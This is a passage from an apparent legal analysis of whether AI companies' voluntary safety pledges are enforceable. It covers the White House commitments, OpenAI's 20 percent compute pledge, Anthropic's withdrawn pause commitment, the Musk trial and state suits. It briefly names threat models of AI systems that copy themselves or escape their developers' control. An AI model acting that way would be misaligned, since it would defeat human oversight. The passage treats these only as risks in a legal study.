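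She would still have to show that a reply within 24 hours would probably have prevented the attack. Contract damages also rarely cover emotional distress, so even a user who wins may recover little for the kind of harm Yolo's users suffered.

### What companies take back in their terms

Companies advertise safety to attract users, while their lawyers write terms of service to limit what a court can enforce. In *Barnes*, Judge O'Scannlain pointed out that a company could easily avoid liability for a promise by disclaiming "any intention to be bound".

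In its terms, Meta makes "no guarantees" that its products "will always be safe, secure, or error-free". The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over its public statements about fighting scam advertisements, and Meta quoted those words in its June response, *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Meta argued that its disclosures contradicted the impression the group accused it of giving. It also argued that the group could not sue in Washington on behalf of Facebook users, because they had agreed to sue only in California. Winters (2026), in *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*, objected on the group's behalf that users accept these terms by ticking a tiny box beside a link.

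Meta also promised in its terms to "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car-engine kit that he saw advertised on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Nelson held that section 230 did not bar the contract claims but barred those for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

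Section 230 shields a platform from liability only for content that someone else supplied. In a later case over scam ads, another court let a negligence claim against Meta proceed because the company's AI tools may have helped create them, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog.

When Calise's contract claim returned to the trial court, Judge Jeffrey White found that Meta had made "unambiguous and well-defined promises". *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains why White also rejected Meta's disclaimers. He found the warranty disclaimer irrelevant because the users had not alleged a breach of warranty, and the cap on damages unconscionable (too one-sided to enforce) because it was so low that nobody would bother to sue.

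Eric Goldman's blog raises a fair objection to treating "appropriate action" as a promise, because the wording does not say who decides what is appropriate. Facebook removed the advertiser that Calise complained about, which then came back under another name. But the users also alleged that Meta told employees to ignore known scam accounts, which would be hard to call appropriate action. As in *Yolo*, a vague promise is easier to enforce against a company that did nothing than against one that tried and failed.

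Meta's remaining defence is a clause saying it is not responsible for what other people do or post. Tech Justice Law and several consumer groups argued in a brief (2026) that this clause covers the scammers' conduct, not Meta's promise to respond to it. That seems the more natural reading. In January 2026, White allowed Meta to appeal early on whether its terms create an enforceable obligation, a question on which he thought judges could reasonably disagree (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit*, 2026). The users filed their answer in July (Dinzeo, *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims*, 2026).

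A company's knowledge of security flaws can also undermine its disclaimer. In *Gerber v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025), the Northern District of California recounted its earlier ruling that Twitter's terms were unconscionable, partly because Twitter had allegedly known of security flaws and declined to fix them.

Disclaimers help a company least against a claim of consumer deception. Small print seldom excuses a misleading advertisement, just as Meta's published statistics did not excuse its safety claims in New Mexico. A state attorney general who brings such a claim never agreed to the terms of service, so the state can ignore a clause that caps damages or requires users to sue in California.

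## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments tested against each rule

AI companies have made their best-known safety promises at government events, in blog posts and in policy documents. Unlike Yahoo, which made its promise to Cecilia Barnes by phone, they did not make these promises to a particular user, and they seldom put them in their terms of service, so a contract claim has little basis. But some of the promises are more specific than the tobacco companies' research pledge. One gives a percentage, and another names the circumstances in which a company would stop work.

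### The commitments and their wording

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it could cause harm. They said they would draw on "independent domain experts" and pay particular attention to dangers including help with making weapons, hacking, and models that can copy themselves.

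They also promised to protect unreleased models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. For each significant new model, they promised to publish a report on its abilities, its limitations and the safety tests they had run.

These promises apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out. If "current" means at the time of each release, the promises don't cover a new model that is only the world's second best. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues.

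In May 2024, sixteen companies and research organisations signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risks below those thresholds.

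That wording is stronger than anything in the White House text. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publish any changes and their reasons.

The companies' own frameworks contain most of the detail. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* notes that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 also had frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

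### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 points taken word for word from the text. Two researchers separately gave each company a yes or no on each point. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. A yes meant the company itself had published enough by the end of 2024 to show it had done what the commitment required, so leaks and news reports did not count.

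OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that doesn't fit the individual scores it reports.)

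The study measured what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company that scored zero on protecting its model weights may have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. Other scores were generous. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

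A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its word. The reporting commitment is an exception, because a company that promises to publish something and doesn't has broken the promise. For example, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI had not published enough about its leading model's limitations or appropriate uses. A regulator could start with such a gap but would still have to show that the model was powerful enough for the commitment to cover it.

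### Outside testing before release

Most people who read about the White House commitments probably concluded that outside experts would test each new model before the public could use it. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that all the companies had committed to this for the first time. In the White House's summary, quoted by CNAS, the companies committed to internal and external security testing of their AI systems "before their release".

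The detailed commitment is looser. It commits companies to a testing regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope", but does not require testing to finish before release, specify how long it should last or define who counts as independent. It also does not require a company to hold back a model that fails.

The looser wording would help the companies most in a negligence case, where a court might hold them only to their exact words, as in *Byers*. It would help less against a deception claim, because the companies did little to correct the public's impression.

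The companies probably meant this promise. Most already ran internal red-teaming when they made it, according to KTVZ. Anthropic says it has since worked with outside testers, including the UK and US governments' AI institutes and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

Performance was less consistent elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every risk on the White House list. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four leading developers had not given the UK's institute the early access they had agreed to. That was a separate agreement, however, and a company could satisfy the White House text by hiring private consultants.

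Suppose a company promises outside testing but releases a model without it, and someone uses the model to make a poison that kills people. The promise is closely connected to the harm, because one purpose of the tests is to find out whether a model gives that kind of help. But a claim for negligent undertaking would face the same objection as the welder's claim in *Solis*, that a company testing its own product is not performing a service for anyone else. The victims' families could not easily show reliance, since the victims may never have heard of the model. The families would also have to prove that a test would have found the problem and that the company would have acted on it.

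The company would face greater legal risk if it falsely stated in a published safety report that independent experts had tested the model. Regulators could treat the statement as deceptive, and investors might be able to sue over it.

The outside tester might face liability of its own, because its position is closer to Dow Chemical's in *Artiglio*. Someone hurt by the model could argue that a careless tester had taken on part of the developer's duty. The California Supreme Court would probably reject that claim for the reasons it gave in *Artiglio*, since a general-purpose model's future victims are even harder to identify in advance than silicone's future users.

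### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on keeping humans in control of AI systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which in practice depends on access to specialised chips.

Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

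OpenAI's promise specified a percentage and a period, but one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, it might have promised the use of 20,000 of them for four years, or only 5,000. It might also have been free to supply almost nothing until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, in which case the deadline has not yet passed. Because the promise covered only the compute secured by July 2023, the original 20 percent would be 2 percent of the total if the company's supply grew tenfold by 2027.

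OpenAI also disputes who was supposed to receive the compute. In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its compute to safety research. The company replied that it had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for a single team. NDTV reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same on social media in August 2024.

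The 2023 announcement partly supports this reply, because OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models safer. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20 percent, it is meeting a less demanding commitment than the one it made.

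The evidence on whether OpenAI meant its promise is mixed. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman then returned. Their account suggests that OpenAI meant it and later changed its priorities. Another source said the team had faced shortages from the start, which fits better with a promise OpenAI never planned to keep.

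Anonymous accounts in a magazine would not prove fraud in court. A plaintiff would want the computing budgets for the second half of 2023. If no budget ever included the promised 20 percent, and executives knew this when they announced the pledge, the budgets would resemble the planning evidence that a promissory fraud claim needs. Altman's 2024 statement matters too, because it renewed the pledge, as the cigarette makers' later assurances renewed theirs.

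The announcement also invited machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs, and access to chips is a large part of what such researchers want from an employer. Someone who left a good job because of the 20 percent would be in a position much like Lazar's in the California case about promised employment. They would still have to show a loss, such as higher pay elsewhere, which might be difficult given OpenAI's salaries.

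Other plaintiffs would have weaker cases. People who paid for ChatGPT in 2023 are unlikely to have chosen it because of research on systems that did not exist yet. OpenAI was privately held, so its investors could not use a public share price to invoke a presumption of reliance, and each would have to prove reliance individually. Anyone claiming physical harm would have to show what the missing research would have discovered. The same difficulty arose with the Frank Statement, and it is worse here because nobody knows whether the research problem can be solved.

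### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally defined levels of AI capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained that the old policy had bound it regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training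 AI models".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone, but it kept a narrower commitment to follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic appears to have withdrawn its commitment to pause rather than broken it. The company wrote that no developer had yet paused while others moved ahead, so it had apparently never stopped because of the commitment. It published the new text, gave its reasons and kept a list of earlier versions. Under *Indian Towing*, this public announcement is a fairly good warning to anyone who was relying on the commitment. It would not help anyone the company had already harmed by breaking the earlier policy.

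A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to pause if it can rewrite the condition for pausing whenever that condition is met. Contract law has a similar idea, the illusory promise, which is not binding because it leaves the person who makes it free to do as they like. The objection would probably defeat a contract claim. It is less damaging to a deception claim, which depends on what readers reasonably understood, and many of them understood that Anthropic would stop.

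The commenter also argued that the promise had always depended mainly on whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was wise. If an internal document from 2023 showed that they had already decided never to pause alone, the promise would have been insincere and potentially fraudulent. Without such a document, a change of mind after more than two years of rapid progress by competitors is a sufficient explanation.

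A business that chose Claude because of the pause commitment might have relied on it. But a customer paying for Claude month by month can usually leave, whereas Gateway Learning's customers had already handed over their personal details. A customer locked into a long contract would have a better argument, particularly if Anthropic's sales staff had used the commitment to win the contract.

In the new policy, Anthropic calls its safety goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals", which a court would probably treat as aspirational. Other parts of the policy are easier to check than the old pause promise was. For example, Anthropic says it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

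Anyone suing Anthropic over its safety policy would need to know which version applied, because a model could cross a threshold in one version without crossing it in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the fourth revision in less than five months. In February, one threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, using 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. By July, it was met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research had probably contributed to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

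Anthropic still lists the Seoul commitments among those it is meeting or working towards. They include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, and it's debatable whether the new policy is consistent with that promise. Anthropic could answer that the clause allowing approaches to evolve covers the paragraph containing the promise, and that it gave its reasons publicly, as the clause requires. A regulator could reply that an ordinary reader who sees the Seoul commitments on the list would assume the company still promises to stop if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. Even if the regulator were right, Anthropic would generally face FTC penalties only if it were already under an order, as Google was.

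### Results for the three promises

An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the earlier cases or from the wording of the promise. The other entries are based on the companies' documents or published accounts.

| | Outside testing (2023) | OpenAI's 20 percent (2023) | Anthropic's pause (2023–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite? | Partly; it lists risks but not the timing or length of tests | Partly; it gives a number but no method of calculation | Partly; the consequence was clear but Anthropic judged the trigger* |
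| Sincere when made? | Probably* | Uncertain; sources disagree about when the shortages began | Probably* |
| Addressed to consumers? | Mainly to the government, though some companies repeated it online | Mainly to researchers* | To the public, including customers* |
| Relied on by anyone? | No obvious person* | Possibly recruits* | Possibly business customers* |
| Connected to physical harm? | Yes, if a test would have revealed the danger* | Only remotely* | Yes, if the condition was met and a pause would have prevented the harm* |
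| Fraud | Weak* | Possible for a recruit, with internal documents* | Weak without evidence of an earlier decision not to pause* |
| Negligent undertaking | Weak* | Very weak* | Weak* |
| Consumer deception | Strong if a company falsely reports a test* | Weak* | Possible over claims that the promise still applies* |
| Investor claims | Possible over a false report* | Weak; investors must each prove reliance* | Possible if the company described the old policy as current* |
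| Contract or estoppel | Very weak* | Possible for a recruit* | Weak unless a customer negotiated for it* |

A law that makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, such as California's SB 53, avoids most of these problems. Anthropic says it publishes a separate compliance framework for that law and treats its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

### Could the FTC enforce the pledges?

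A few days after the White House event, the law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could act against a company that broke its commitments, so they were not really voluntary. Senior officials from all seven companies had affirmed the commitments in public, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had then posted or explained them on their own websites. The firm acknowledged that many of the commitments were vague or concerned the future, but thought that the promises to test models and to report their abilities and limits were specific enough to enforce straight away.

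The argument is sound under the statute, and an FTC case would avoid the reliance and injury problems in the table. But the Safe Harbor cases that Kelley Drye relies on were mostly about lapsed certificates. The AI commitments have no certificate, so someone would have to decide whether a company's testing was good enough.

The wording of the commitments makes that decision harder. A company that promises to "prioritize" research on bias has said little more than Cigna did when it told investors it had compliance procedures. Kelley Drye conceded that such wording gave the companies "wiggle room", and that some of the commitments described things they already did. The FTC's approach of judging the overall impression helps only if the impression is clear. It would help with the commitment on outside testing, where the public summary was much firmer than the text.

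The companies could also argue that they were speaking to the government. *Kasky* requires an audience of customers, and a ceremony with the president fits that requirement poorly. Companies that hope to shape future laws are also taking part in politics. But Microsoft, Google and OpenAI weakened this argument by posting or explaining the pledges on their own websites, where customers could read them.

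The companies' best defence is probably that their commitments were not material to consumers. To rebut the FTC's presumption that safety claims are material, a company could produce a survey showing that people choose a chatbot for its price and the quality of its answers, and that almost nobody has heard of the commitments. That evidence would be persuasive for a promise to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since the buyer is not the person most at risk. It would be much less persuasive for a promise to protect children, which parents do consider when they choose an app.

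The FTC must also want to bring the case. Kelley Drye thought in 2023 that it probably would, and the agency was then investigating OpenAI. Priorities changed under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

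In December 2025, an executive order directed the FTC to explain how its rules on deception apply to AI models, and when those rules override state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. The FTC proposed a policy statement on AI in July 2026. The order dealt with the content of models' answers, which has little to do with whether a developer keeps a promise to test its models. A policy statement also cannot amend the FTC Act, so a future commission could still bring a case over a false safety pledge. State attorneys general do not have to follow the FTC's priorities.

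Even a successful first case would probably end in an order rather than a fine, though a later misstatement could then lead to a large fine, as it did for Google.

### A pledge as evidence of reasonable care

An injured person may not need the pledge to establish that an AI developer owed them a duty. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says AI developers already owe reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. If a court accepts that a duty exists, the plaintiff must show what a careful developer would have done, and the industry's safety commitments can help show this.

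The classic case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale in March 1928, and the barges sank. Weather warnings had gone out by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios, so the owners could say they had done what nearly everyone else did. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He reasoned that common practice usually indicates what is reasonable, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, so courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

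*The T.J. Hooper* helps AI plaintiffs in two ways. If most developers test their models for a particular danger, a developer that skips the test will have to explain why, whether or not it signed a voluntary commitment. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If only one or two developers run the test, a plaintiff can still cite them to show that the precaution was available and affordable, just as one line of tugs in that case already carried radios.

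Wildeford describes how a voluntary commitment can become a custom of this kind. One company adopts a practice, governments persuade others to promise the same, experts come to regard it as sensible, and courts then expect it. This process is still at an early stage for AI. Reporting what models can do looks like a custom, since all sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues did it, but only two had published evidence of outside or internal attacks on their models covering the full list of risks, too few to suggest a custom. A signature on a pledge is also weaker evidence of custom than a record of carrying it out.

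A careful company's own rules may set a higher standard than the law does. The Indiana Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), where a customer had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area. The trial judge told the jury that the store's manuals were evidence of the care Wal-Mart considered ordinary. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It said the jury could hear about the manuals, but a company that decides to do more than ordinary care requires does not change what ordinary care is. The court wanted companies to be able to adopt the best practices without turning them into legal obligations.

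Under that approach, a plaintiff hurt by an untested AI model could show the jury a framework in which the developer had promised outside tests. The framework would be good evidence that the developer knew about the danger and thought the tests were practical, but it would not settle whether skipping them was negligent. The developer could argue that it had set itself an unusually high standard and failed to meet it, though that would be a hard argument to make to a jury after someone has been badly hurt.

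The frameworks may be more useful as evidence that companies could foresee misuse than as promises. A developer is often not liable for a criminal's misuse of its product if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which supports a finding that they could foresee it. A company that has published thresholds for models that could help people make biological weapons will struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable.

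A court may block a case even when the harm was foreseeable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad policy. Courts might do the same for AI developers. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank password is stolen and who never learns that the thief used AI. For the largest disasters, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would not give it enough reason to be careful.

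Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers but warns that it can discourage them from investigating risks and telling the public about them. For example, developers might avoid publishing a detailed safety framework because every threshold and test in it could become an exhibit at trial. This concern is more serious for AI than for most products in the earlier cases, because outsiders depend heavily on developers to learn about the dangers. Ramakrishnan's main solution is regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

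He also proposes a change that would make pledges matter less in court. If a model did something that would be a serious wrong for a person to do, such as breaking into a bank account, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. The plaintiff would not need to know which tests the developer had promised or skipped.

Until courts adopt something like that, the value of the commitments as evidence depends on whether companies keep them. Wildeford notes that companies can withdraw a pledge at any time with few immediate consequences, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition makes withdrawal more likely, because a company that keeps an expensive precaution after its rivals drop it may lose business to them. If enough developers drop the precaution, a defendant could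 argue that it is no longer normal practice. *The T.J. Hooper* would still allow the court to require it, but the plaintiff would have to persuade the court that the whole industry was wrong.

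## Suits and settlements over AI companies' promises

The best-known lawsuit over an AI company's promises ended in May 2026 without a ruling on whether the promises were binding. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and provided much of its early funding, accused it of abandoning a commitment to develop AI safely as a non-profit. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. By then two state attorneys general had obtained signed safety undertakings from OpenAI without a trial. Florida and a group of non-profits have since brought broader suits, which are still pending.

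### Musk's donations and the founding promise

OpenAI said at its launch that it would work for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk donated about $38 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft soon invested $1 billion in it. Musk sued in 2024. His lawyer told the jury that the for-profit arm was like a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal.

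Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose, the recipient may hold it in trust and have to use it for that purpose. This differs from a contract because the donor gets nothing in return. The donor must prove what purpose came with the gift, and Musk's proof was uncertain. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

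In January 2026, in an order published by FindLaw, she refused to dismiss four claims against OpenAI:

- breach of charitable trust;
- promissory fraud;
- constructive fraud, which means misleading someone in breach of a duty of trust, even without intending to deceive;
- unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep.

Breach of contract was not among them. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported that she also let Musk pursue Microsoft for allegedly helping OpenAI breach the trust, but dismissed the other claims against Microsoft.

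Musk had evidence that plaintiffs in promissory fraud cases rarely find, the private diary of OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a 2017 entry in which Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Musk's lawyer said the evidence showed OpenAI's leaders had given Musk assurances they knew were false. But Brockman also wrote that "[we] cannot say we are committed to the non-profit", which could mean he was reluctant to make a promise he might not keep. A jury would have had to decide what the founders then told Musk.

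Musk dropped both fraud claims just before the trial, so no jury decided them. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), Musk said this would streamline the case. He was no longer seeking compensation for himself and wanted the money to go to OpenAI's non-profit. The judge had ruled that this also barred him from winning punitive damages, so the fraud claims added little to his case. Fortune (2026) reported that he also asked the court to restore OpenAI's non-profit status and remove Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI, both executives and Microsoft denied wrongdoing.

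### A verdict about dates

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. The period generally starts when the plaintiff learns, or should have learned, of the wrong. For the trust claim, the cut-off was August 5, 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

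The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims. The jurors had answered questions only about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken one.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, such as when someone learned of a plan. If Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial.

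Musk's case was mostly about who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it, so even a verdict for him might have done little to clarify liability for broken safety promises. The jury could have found that OpenAI misused a charity's money without considering whether the company had tested its models properly.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they did not have to show that they had given OpenAI anything. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states had a say when the company proposed in December 2024 to end its non-profit's control of the business. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter.

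In October 2025, both states agreed not to oppose the revised plan in return for a set of commitments. Delaware summarised its terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's terms are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main safety terms are:

- On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
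- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the non-profit. It can require precautions or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend all its board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
- OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

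The last term is about as vague as the White House commitments, but the others are definite enough that a judge could tell whether OpenAI had complied.

These undertakings are much harder to escape than a public pledge. OpenAI received something in exchange for them, and California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw by publishing a new version, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The requirement that directors put the mission first on safety is also in the for-profit company's certificate of incorporation, so it binds them under corporate law too.

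California's attorney general can also find out about a problem without waiting for a whistleblower. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter. The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's powers.

The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. It applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so a ChatGPT user or an OpenAI employee probably could not sue under it. It sets no penalty for a breach, and the most likely remedy would be an order to comply. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, and her office considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

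These terms are weak because they mostly settle who decides about safety and leave open what those people must decide. The committee may halt a dangerous model but doesn't have to, so OpenAI could be keeping its word even if the committee approved every release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That control also lasts only while the non-profit holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up.

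Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, was less dismissive. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it counted 20 concessions and called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Florida's suit and the 20 percent

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, mainly over harm it says ChatGPT caused to users and victims of violence. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to the superalignment team. According to the complaint, the team received only 1 to 2 percent, much of it on the company's oldest and worst chips.

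These figures come from a New Yorker article and match what Kahn's sources said about the shortages, but OpenAI's own records have not yet confirmed them. Florida also dates the pledge to 2022, a year too early. If the suit survives long enough, the plaintiff can demand internal documents such as computing budgets, which could help settle the dispute over what OpenAI promised and delivered.

A second allegation concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks before a release. According to the state, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, tested it for one week when it needed months, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida quotes the company's preparedness team as admitting that the process was "squeezed". Much of this account also comes from press reports.

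Neither alleged breach is a separate claim. The state lists five deceptions under its consumer-protection law, and the 20 percent pledge is not one of them. In the closest one, the state alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". This is a sensible choice because that statement is about current testing rather than the future. The broken pledge can still serve as evidence that OpenAI's claims to put safety first were misleading. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, also focusing on ChatGPT's safety and accusing the company of misleading consumers and hiding known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

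Florida alleges in its negligence claim that OpenAI's duties "were assumed voluntarily". The state says OpenAI assumed them by selling ChatGPT in Florida, not by making a pledge, though the wording resembles a claim of negligent undertaking. Courts rejected a similar argument about marketing in the tobacco cases, but Florida may not need that argument, because sellers already owe their users reasonable care.

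In September, Florida requested an order barring OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added more safeguards.

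That is itself a new voluntary safety promise, and OpenAI apparently decides which safeguards are enough. It would be much easier to enforce if OpenAI put it in a written agreement that the judge approved, because breaking a court order can be contempt.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. The plaintiffs want a court order stopping further development of the most advanced models, including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

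The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- AI systems that improve themselves;
- the development of AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence;
- the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the release of systems that hack other people's computers;
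- the release of systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. None of the five practices is a broken promise, and under this theory a company could lose the case even if it fully followed its safety framework.

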